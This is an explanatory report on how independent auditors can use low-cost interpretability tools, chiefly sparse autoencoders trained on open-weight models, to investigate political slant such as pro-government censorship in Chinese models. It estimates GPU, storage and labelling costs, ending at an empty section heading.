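# Low-cost interpretability tools and independent auditing of open-weight models

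## What does inspecting a model from the inside involve, and who can do it?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, that developers seldom publish the training data or code as well. Even without these, a person who has the weights can question the model, record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and change those numbers while it runs. Researchers in interpretability try to make sense of such recordings. An audit is a structured examination of a model for problems that its users or the public would want to know about. A newer question is whether academics,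 regulators and independent auditors can use interpretability in audits at low cost and without the developer's help.

### What the answers leave uncertain

Suppose an auditor downloads Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and wants to know whether it favours the Chinese government. The obvious method is to ask it questions and read the answers. Studies of this kind have found large differences between models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American reference models. But the size of the effect depends on how the auditor asks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) found that this model, also Chinese and open-weight, agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when questioned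 in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English.

A false answer is also hard to interpret. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of them and GPT-4o refused none. Some Chinese models also gave answers that were plainly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Such errors could come from missing knowledge or from training that suppresses the truth. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally get the same facts right, so a wrong answer on its own does not show that the model lacks the facts.

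Careful questioning can narrow down why a model refuses a request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept each request the same and changed only the country it concerned. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional, which general caution would not explain. The experiment could not separate restrictions in the weights from restrictions in the software that a company wraps around its model. That difference can matter a lot. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1 through the developer's own online service, got different results from an earlier study of smaller derived versions, and gives the choice of version as a likely reason.

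Pan and Xu considered training data, commercial aims and government regulation as possible sources of a model's slant. The gap between Chinese and other models shrank on less sensitive topics, which supports regulation as an explanation, but Pan and Xu say their design does not establish a cause. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, showed that state control of the media can shape a model through its training text, wherever its developer is based. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* describes an audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English. A slanted answer therefore may not reflect any decision by the developer. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*,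 Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that both the language of the prompt and the model's region of origin affected the portrayal. They thought the causes were hard to separate because they could see only inputs and outputs.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, investigated the same question by comparing the internal activity of Qwen3-8B with that of Llama 3.1 8B, from the American company Meta. Although their method did not search specifically for political differences, they found a component in Qwen that they labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama that they labelled "American exceptionalism". Strengthening or weakening the Qwen component switched censorship and pro-government answers on and off. At least part of the behaviour is therefore in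 the weights, but the experiment does not show who or what put it there.

### From text to activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and ends with a score for every token that might come next. The lists it computes along the way are its activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running total per token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this total, the residual stream, as a channel that carries information between all the layers. It starts as a list of numbers representing the token. An attention layer adds information from other tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, processes the updated total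 and adds its result. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the initial list and everything the layers have added so far. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and an auditor can record it for every token at every layer.

The residual stream is hard to interpret because its individual entries have no special meaning. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and have a model that behaves identically. Neurons are better candidates because the model processes each of them separately, but they are often hard to interpret too. In one small model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

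Superposition originally motivated dictionaries. It is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in a tiny network trained to compress five input features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network represented more of them, at narrower angles. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature also registers faintly as its neighbours. This matters little if features seldom occur together, and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero removes much of the noise. Elhage,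 Hume and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Learning a dictionary

If superposition holds, reading an activation vector means finding the directions and working out which few of them are in use. A learned set of directions is called a dictionary, and each direction is called a feature. Researchers usually learn a dictionary by training a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

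Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, set it out as follows. Let h be an activation vector with d entries. An encoder computes z = f(h), a list of m coefficients, one for each feature, where m is usually much larger than d. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as b + Dz. Here b is a fixed offset, and each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts f, b and D to make the following quantity small on average:

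‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second is a sparsity penalty. In the simplest version, Ω(z) is the sum of the coefficients, which are all non-negative, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some later designs instead keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the others to zero. No one specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should learn. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

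A small example shows what the two terms do. The activations have only two entries, the offset is zero, and there are three features: "government" with direction (1, 0), "sport" with direction (−0.5, 0.87) and "cookery" with direction (−0.5, −0.87). The directions are 120 degrees apart. A text only about sport, at strength 2, gives h = (−1, 1.73), and neither entry alone represents "sport". The encoder measures how far h points along each direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, then replaces negative results with zero. The raw results are −1, 2 and −1, so z = (0, 2, 0), from which the decoder rebuilds h exactly.

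A text about a government paying for a stadium is harder. With government at strength 2 and sport at strength 1, h = (1.5, 0.87). The coefficients (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) both rebuild h exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but the second set wrongly includes cookery. The penalty makes the first set better. With λ at 0.1, its loss is 0.3, compared with 0.6 for the second. The simple encoder finds neither set. Its raw results are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so z = (1.5, 0, 0) and the rebuilt vector is (1.5, 0). Sport is left in the reconstruction error, and the loss is 0.9. An auditor who looked only at the features would conclude that the text had nothing to do with sport.

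A trained encoder does better than this one but still has the same problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a single encoder for all inputs can miss the best sparse description of a particular input, and that an inactive feature does not prove the information is missing.

An SAE reconstructs the activations it takes as input. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features describe a step of computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 features each to study Qwen3 models. The argument from superposition is somewhat disputed for transcoders, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many of their features as "neurons in disguise". A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), uses one list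 of coefficients to reconstruct the activations of several layers, or of several models, at once. The ability to handle several models made the comparison of Qwen with Llama possible. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model and let the two share the rest, so that the reserved features could capture differences between the models.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces directions that are numbered but not named. To name one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages where that direction's coefficient is highest, and looks for what they have in common. Researchers often use a second language model to propose a label from these passages.

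A feature's label is a hypothesis, and the passages that activate the feature most strongly are weak evidence for it. If those passages all concern Tiananmen Square, the feature might respond to the events of June 1989, to protest in general, or to Beijing. Testing it on passages about protests in Prague and restaurants in Beijing would help distinguish these possibilities. Lamsiyah and colleagues call for this kind of test, using unseen text that includes deliberate near misses. They also cite experiments in which dictionaries for networks with random weights got scores similar to those for trained networks on automatic measures of interpretability. A respectable average score therefore does not show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned.

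The other main check is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and seeing whether the output changes as the label predicts. If a researcher changes the coefficients from z to z′ and feeds the model the rebuilt vector b + Dz′, the model also loses everything the dictionary failed to capture. Using h + D(z′ − z) instead avoids this because it preserves the reconstruction error. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the "American exceptionalism" feature, Llama asserted American superiority, but weakening it had no effect they could interpret. A successful edit shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but it takes further evidence to show that the unedited model relies on that feature.

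### Levels of access

Someone who can only send questions to a model through a company's website cannot inspect it from the inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels of access, and downloadable weights provide most of them.

| Level | What the auditor has | What it makes possible | Do open weights give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
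| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, hand-written attacks | Yes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next token | Attacks that use those probabilities | Yes |
| White-box | Weights and activations, with the ability to change them | Dictionaries, steering, further training to expose dormant abilities | Yes |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results, help from the developer's staff | Tracing a problem to a dataset or a decision | Seldom |

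Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says white-box access typically does not. The narrower definition fits open-weight models better because developers usually don't release the training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also makes a case for black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. Outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice, and wider access can expose trade secrets or help attackers. The concern about trade secrets matters little once a company has published its weights. Outputs from the developer's own service are still useful evidence, because a download does not include that service's filters, standing instructions and usage logs. *AI Forensics Across White-,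 Grey-, and Black-Box Access* names the outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who sees only the service. A regulator with downloaded weights is in nearly the opposite position. Access to both the service and the weights is useful because, if a slant persists when the auditor runs the downloaded model on its own, the company's filters cannot be its only source.

### Permission, tools and money

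An auditor with complete access to the weights may still depend on the developer for permission, tools or money.

An inspection is independent of the developer's permission if the company cannot refuse it, limit it or hold back its results. Open weights mostly achieve this, although licences still apply and their terms vary. Alibaba released Qwen3 under a standard open-source licence, whereas Google wrote its own terms for its Gemma models. An auditor without a legal right of access still depends on the developer to release the weights of its next model.

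An auditor who can inspect a model may still depend on tools its developer made. Anyone inspecting Gemma 3 can use Gemma Scope 2, a ready-made set of dictionaries, but Google made these as well as the model, so it chose the text they were trained on and the parts of the model they cover. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists public transcoders for Qwen3 from a researcher outside Alibaba, the model's developer. An auditor can also train a dictionary from scratch.

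Funding for this work includes salaries, grants and computing time. Bricken and Jiralerspong didn't need permission from Alibaba or Meta to compare Qwen with Llama, and they used neither company's dictionaries. But Bricken works at Anthropic, which competes with both companies, and Jiralerspong was an Anthropic Fellow. A reader may fairly want someone with no stake in the market to repeat the work, and since the weights and training code are public, anyone with suitable hardware could. Casademunt and colleagues studied the internals only of models that fit on a single graphics processor, so that other researchers could more easily do the same.

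## What does it cost to train a dictionary?

Training a few dictionaries on one layer of a small model costs a few dollars in rented computing. For the largest open-weight models, the computing for one layer would cost only hundreds of dollars, but an auditor would have to rent ten or twenty graphics processors (GPUs) at once to load the model. Training dictionaries for every layer costs far more, and labelling all the features can cost more than training the dictionaries.

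### From text to labelled features

An auditor begins by choosing a model, a layer and a body of text. The text is easy to get. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the *Llama Scope* dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained Google's *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma 2 on the same kind of text that Google had used to train the first Gemma models, which outsiders cannot do. The choice of text limits what a dictionary can learn. A subject that appears once in a million tokens appears only about 200 times in 200 million, so an auditor interested in a rare subject would want to add documents about it.

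The next step is to run the text through the model and collect the activations at the chosen layer. This takes GPU time and enough GPU memory to hold the model. It also produces a lot of data. A token takes up 2 bytes as text but about 8,000 bytes as an activation vector from Llama 3.1 8B, according to He and colleagues. The auditor can save the activations to disk, or use them immediately and discard them.

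Google saved the model's activations to disk, which lets a team train many dictionaries on one layer after running the model only once. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. But the disks have to be fast. A single SAE on Gemma 2 9B needed more than a gigabyte of data per second to keep the processors busy, so Google built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training jobs.

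At Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes, He and colleagues trained dictionaries without storing the activations on disk. Their software fills a buffer with activations, trains on half of them in random order, and then runs the model again to refill the buffer. The random order matters because activations from the same document resemble one another. With this method, one Nvidia A100 GPU is enough to train SAEs on a model with 8 billion parameters. Saving the activations first would require about 2 terabytes of disk space and a reading speed of 500 megabytes per second. The drawback is that two dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer each need their own run of the model. Lieberum and colleagues accept that generating activations as needed is better for a team that is short of fast disks or knows all its settings in advance.

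Training the SAE takes GPU time and enough memory to hold it. Auditors usually have to train several, because nobody knows beforehand how heavily to penalise active features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for example, compares SAEs at six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

After training, the auditor checks for dead features, which never or almost never become active and so waste the money spent training them. He et al. run 100,000 tokens through the SAE and accept about 10% of features staying inactive. They also want fewer than 2% to be active on more than a tenth of tokens, because such features are hard to interpret. An inactive feature isn't always a failure, since it may respond to something that doesn't appear in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. The check takes little computing, but a bad result means another training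 run. To avoid one, He et al. let the SAE use thousands of features per token at first and cut the number to 50 over the first tenth of training. Almost all features then came into use from the start, whereas without this schedule features began to activate only about a third of the way through.

The last step is labelling. The auditor pays for a second language model by the token or runs one on rented GPUs.

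### Counting the operations

One can estimate the GPU time from the sizes of the model and the dictionary. An SAE with m features, trained on activations with d entries, has an encoder and a decoder with d × m parameters each, or about 2dm in total. Using a parameter on one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, a standard rule that *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) also applies to language models. For the SAE, this comes to about 12dm operations per token.

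The language model only has to run, which takes about two operations per active parameter. In a small model all the parameters are active. Most very large models are mixtures of experts: they contain many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few. If N is the number of active parameters, T the number of tokens, and k the number of SAEs that learn from the same activations, then

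operations ≈ T × (2N + 12dmk)

For a single SAE, the two terms are equal when m = N/6d. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters and activations with 2,304 entries, that is about 190,000 features. Most of the money goes on running the model if the dictionary is smaller than this, and on training the SAE if it is larger. Memory also becomes a problem with larger dictionaries. Training software typically keeps three extra numbers for each parameter to work out how to update it. At four bytes per number, an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B would take up about 77 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU.

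*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* converts operations into dollars by assuming that a GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2 an hour. The speed is about 40% of the maximum for an Nvidia H100, a common GPU in data centres. That is realistic for training an SAE, since Lieberum and colleagues reached 51% of the maximum on Google's own chips. The price dates from October 2025, and rental prices vary between suppliers. On these assumptions, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. All the dollar figures for GPU time below are estimates at $2 an hour, so they double for an auditor who pays $4.

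### A small model

Suppose an auditor wants to train six SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 features and a different level of sparsity, using 200 million tokens of text. Each SAE has about 75 million parameters and needs 450 million operations per token, so training all six takes 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Running the model on the text takes another 1.0 × 10¹⁸. The total of 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations takes 66 minutes on one GPU and costs $2.20. If the layer is halfway up the model, the auditor can skip the layers above it, which reduces the total to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, the time to 44 minutes and the cost to $1.50.

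One of the researchers behind SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, put the cost of the same job at about $1, including the activations. The two figures agree well, given how much rents and speeds vary. Both assume that the six SAEs share one run of the model. If the auditor ran the whole model separately for each SAE, the total would be about $9.

Measured training times are of the same order. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports that training 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B took 17 hours on two GPUs, or just over one GPU-hour each, with about 500 million tokens per SAE. Each SAE for Gemma 2 9B took four GPU-hours. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 3 hours on an H100 for an SAE trained on 300 million tokens and 12 hours for one trained on 1.5 billion. These runs would cost $6 and $24.

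Larger dictionaries and more text quickly raise the cost. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B with 64 times as many features as the activations have entries. Training it on 80 gigabytes of text took 116 GPU-hours, or about $230. An SAE with the same ratio for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on the same text, took 352 GPU-hours, or about $700. The second model is slightly smaller, so by the formula its SAE should have cost less, but it cost about three times as much. Evidently, how well the software keeps the GPUs busy can matter as much as the number of operations.

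A whole project also costs much more than its final training runs. The experiments reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours, or $2,000 to $2,400, not counting exploratory runs. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, training the 16 SAEs for language models took about 84 GPU-hours, while testing them took 500 to 650. The whole project used two to three times as much compute as all the listed experiments combined. Testing used so much compute because the researchers ran six evaluations on each of 244 snapshots saved during training. An auditor who tests only the finished SAE would need two or three GPU-hours for the same six evaluations, about as much as it takes to train a small SAE.

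### A model too big for one machine

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. Different tokens use different experts, so all 671 billion have to be in memory, where they take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server usually has eight GPUs, and eight 80-gigabyte GPUs hold only 640 gigabytes, so an auditor would probably rent two servers. Their sixteen GPUs cost $32 an hour, including any time they sit idle.

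The computing itself is affordable. R1's activations have 7,168 entries, and training one SAE with 65,536 features on a billion tokens would take 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, 93% of them to run the model. That is 55 GPU-hours, or $110. The actual figure could easily be several times higher, because GPUs that share a model spend time exchanging data. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the job would take 16 GPUs about a day and a half and cost $1,100. A university group could find that sum, but a group that owns only one or two GPUs could not start the job. An auditor who only wants to record activations can save some memory by leaving out the layers above the chosen one, but steering requires the whole model.

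Saving the activations for 1 billion tokens, at 7,168 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number, would take about 14 terabytes. A few ordinary hard drives could hold that.

The leading open-weight model of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is four times as large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It came first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3's dimensions should still apply. Moonshot AI's documentation for the earlier model, *Kimi K3*, gives an activation size of 7,168, the same as R1's,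 so a billion tokens of activations would still fit in 14 terabytes.

K3's weights need far more memory than R1's. At four bits per parameter, the format Moonshot used for most of K3, they take up 1.4 terabytes and would fill eighteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. At 16 bits, they take up 5.6 terabytes and would fill seventy. SemiAnalysis explains in *Kimi K3* that some parts of the model, including its attention layers, are not in the four-bit format, so the true minimum is a little above eighteen. SemiAnalysis also reports that Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more processors. At $2 an hour each, 64 would cost $128 an hour, although an auditor might need fewer because it does not have to serve thousands of users at once. Newer GPUs have more memory, so fewer would be needed, but each would cost more to rent.

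| Estimate | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs for one layer | Six, 16,384 features each | One, 65,536 features | One, 65,536 features |
| Training text | 200 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens |
| Memory for the weights | 5 GB (2 bytes per parameter) | 671 GB (1 byte) | 1,400 GB (half a byte) |
| 80 GB GPUs needed to hold the weights | 1 | 9 | 18 |
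| Operations to run the model | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations to train the SAEs | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPU-hours | 1.1 | 55 | 148 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $2 | $110 | $300 |
| Disk space to save the activations | 0.9 TB | 14 TB | 14 TB |

Kimi K3's architecture also presents a difficulty, separate from the model's size. SAEs usually learn from the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads. According to SemiAnalysis, K3's layers instead retrieve selected results from earlier layers. An auditor would have to work out which activations to record before spending anything on GPUs, and might need to change software written for other models.

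### Every layer at once

A single dictionary covers one place in the model. An auditor who does not know where to look, or who wants to follow a computation from layer to layer, needs many. Teams with large budgets have trained suites of dictionaries that cover every layer, usually with separate ones for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs if you count versions with different sparsity. They trained the smallest on 4 billion tokens each and the largest on 16 billion, which is 20 to 80 times as much text as the small example above used. An SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

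The whole project used more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by the rule of six its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that is about 44,000 GPU-hours, or nearly $90,000. The activations took up about 20 pebibytes, enough to fill more than a thousand 20-terabyte hard drives. Google stored each number in four bytes, and using two would have halved the space. Lieberum and colleagues released the suite partly because they thought such costs were holding back research outside industry.

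Llama Scope, built by a mainly academic team, has 256 dictionaries, two sizes for each of four positions in each of Llama's 32 layers. They total about 170 billion parameters, over twenty times as many as the model. For every billion tokens of text, training them all would take about $1,400 of GPU time by the formula above, and running the whole model afresh for each dictionary would add about $5,700. Running the model once and saving the activations would instead add only about $20 of GPU time, but would take roughly a petabyte of disk space for the same billion tokens. A company with a large storage system will naturally save the activations, while a university may find it easier to pay for the extra GPU time.

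Dictionaries that span several layers are even harder to train. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes some for Gemma 3, alongside SAEs and transcoders for every layer. If features from each layer can help rebuild every other layer, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, so a dictionary for eight layers is about four times as large as one for four. The number of operations grows in the same way unless the software skips inactive features. Google's software skipped them, but the parameters still had to be spread over many chips. The suite includes four-layer crosscoders for all five model sizes, but it has transcoders that span every layer only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

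### The price of a label

Llama Scope used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label 768 of its roughly 21 million features. For each feature, GPT-4o read the 20 passages with the strongest activations, wrote a description, and scored the clarity of the pattern from 1 to 5. A manual check of some of the 768 found no discernible pattern in about 10% of those checked.

Kimi K3 costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written on Moonshot's own service, according to SemiAnalysis. At those prices, one label would cost about 0.9 cents if each passage has 100 tokens and the labelling model writes 200 tokens in reply. Labelling a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $150, and labelling all six dictionaries in the small example would cost nearly $900, compared with about $2 to train them. Labelling the 30 million features of Gemma Scope would cost about $270,000, three times the estimated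 cost of the computing.

Labels can be cheaper. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports a cost of about $300 for roughly 840,000 short descriptions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, or 0.04 cents each. At that price, 16,384 labels would cost about $6. This is better read as a lower limit, because describing Wikipedia topics, as Sonnet did there, is easier than finding what 20 passages have in common.

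Checking the labels costs extra. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model a feature's description and a shuffled set of passages, and asked it to pick out those that activate the feature. This second request for every feature roughly doubles the bill. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* used about 72 GPU-hours to score the labels of SAE features, including 59 GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion parameters.

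An auditor with a specific question can avoid most of this expense by running relevant text through the model and labelling only the features that activate on it. At a cent each, 500 labels cost $5.

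## How far can the cost be cut before quality suffers?

An auditor can cut storage, memory or computing by half or more with little effect on the usual test scores. But those scores are averages over ordinary text, so they can stay high even when the auditor's tools miss something rare, which is often what the auditor is looking for. The cuts can also change which features the tools find without changing the score.

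### Reusing stored activations

An SAE can be trained on the same activations more than once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) went through 5 to 50 million stored activations up to three times. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested how far this reuse can go. They fixed the total number of activations an SAE would see, counting repeats, and varied how many were different, from all of them to a small store repeated 128 times. They trained 96 SAEs on one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in unseen activations that an SAE reconstructs.

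Reusing a very small store of activations clearly reduced quality. With 16,000 features and 128 million activations in total, explained variance was 0.580 when only one million activations were distinct and 0.639 when all were. Larger stores soon brought little further improvement. In the longest runs, of 1.28 billion activations, a store of 20 million used 64 times came within 0.005 of the best result for 16,000 features and cut storage from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes. Doubling the number of features roughly doubled the store required, so 128,000 features needed 160 million activations, which cut storage eightfold.

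The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to these runs converts repeated activations into an equivalent number of fresh ones:

N = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of different activations, R is how many times each is repeated after its first use, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. R* is about 24 for 16,000 features and 8 for 128,000, so large dictionaries get less out of repetition. The law then predicts explained variance from N, in millions, and the number of features D, in thousands:

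explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N^(−0.477)

The second term is the penalty for a limited dictionary and the third is the penalty for limited data. With 64,000 features and 80 million activations, each used 16 times, R is 15 and R* is 11.6, so the 1.28 billion training examples are equivalent to about 750 million fresh ones. This lowers explained variance by only 0.004, because the data penalty is already so small.

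The flattening also appeared in an early and a late layer of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, in three SAE designs, and on mathematical text and Python code. The exact numbers are less certain because they come from single training runs on one layer of one model, and because halving the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 often doubles the store.

If the pattern held for DeepSeek-R1, an auditor would save a lot of computing, because running the model accounts for 93% of the computing for an SAE. Recording 80 million activations instead of a billion would cut the estimated computing from 55 GPU-hours to 8, and the disk space from 14 terabytes to about 1.1. The auditor would need the sixteen rented GPUs only to record the activations, which would take around a quarter of an hour at full speed, and could then train the SAE on a single GPU. These figures are calculations, though, and Koriagin and colleagues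 did not time complete training runs or test a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

Reusing stored activations cannot supply features that are missing from the store. If activations were independent, a feature that occurs with probability p would be missing from a store of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. For a subject that comes up once in 10 million tokens, a store of 20 million would have about a 14% chance of containing no examples, while 1.28 billion fresh activations would contain about 128. In real text, mentions cluster in a few documents, which makes a miss more likely. Explained variance would hardly change if the subject were missing, so the auditor would get no warning from it.

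### Training on fewer tokens

SAEs can also be trained on less data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. It tested four SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M, a small research model. One measure, "predictions preserved", is how well the language model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Another is absorption, which happens when a specific feature responds in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for Asia might fail to respond to India.

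The scores below are for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features, about 80 of them active per token. The last row is for the same design and model.

| Measure (higher is better) | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
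| Freedom from absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| Changing one attribute and leaving others alone | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Removing unwanted knowledge | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| Features that match the 500M SAE | 2% | 17% | 29% | – |

More data reliably improves the first score, but only slightly. The other scores show no clear trend, though absorption is often worse with more data. Based on these scores alone, an auditor might reasonably stop at 25 million activations.

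The last row gives a reason not to. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature of a small-budget SAE with one feature of the 500-million SAE, choosing the pairs to make their directions agree as closely as possible overall. They did this once with the directions the encoder uses to detect features and once with those the decoder uses to rebuild activations. At 5 million, 67% of features had the same partner in both pairings, but only 2% also had a cosine similarity above 0.7 both times (1 means the same direction). One loosely matched pair consisted of a feature for cancer and other medical topics and a feature for mathematical expressions and code. In a closely matched pair, both features responded to comparative adjectives.

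Two dictionaries can score alike and contain different features because the scores measure each dictionary as a whole, and many sets of directions can rebuild the same activations about equally well. Even with equal data, a perfect match would be unlikely, because earlier work cited by Ghosh and colleagues found substantially different features in SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. The 29% therefore partly reflects a general instability of SAEs. The figure might have been even lower with different starting values. Two of the three example pairs in the study have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random values.

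The share of matching features rose with the data budget for every model tested. On Qwen3-8B it went from 1% to 18% for the same design, and from 19% to 30% for the simplest kind of SAE. A small budget is probably enough to find out whether a concept is detectable, but an auditor who plans to report that a model has a particular feature should train a second dictionary and check that the feature appears again. Koriagin and colleagues did not make this comparison for repeated activations, so it is unclear whether reusing activations affects which features an SAE learns.

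The saving is also smaller than the budgets suggest. The language model had to process 500 million tokens to produce the 5 million activations, which were a random 1% of the total. An auditor could instead process only 5 million tokens and keep every activation. This would take a hundredth of the compute for running the language model, but the activations would come from far fewer documents.

Ghosh and colleagues tried to solve the problem by choosing more varied activations, picking those farthest from the ones already chosen. This gave better scores for automatic labels in 79% of comparisons, but the SAEs preserved the model's predictions less well. The method favours unusually large activations. In Gemma, those it chose at the smallest budget were 29% larger than average.

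### Storing numbers in fewer bits

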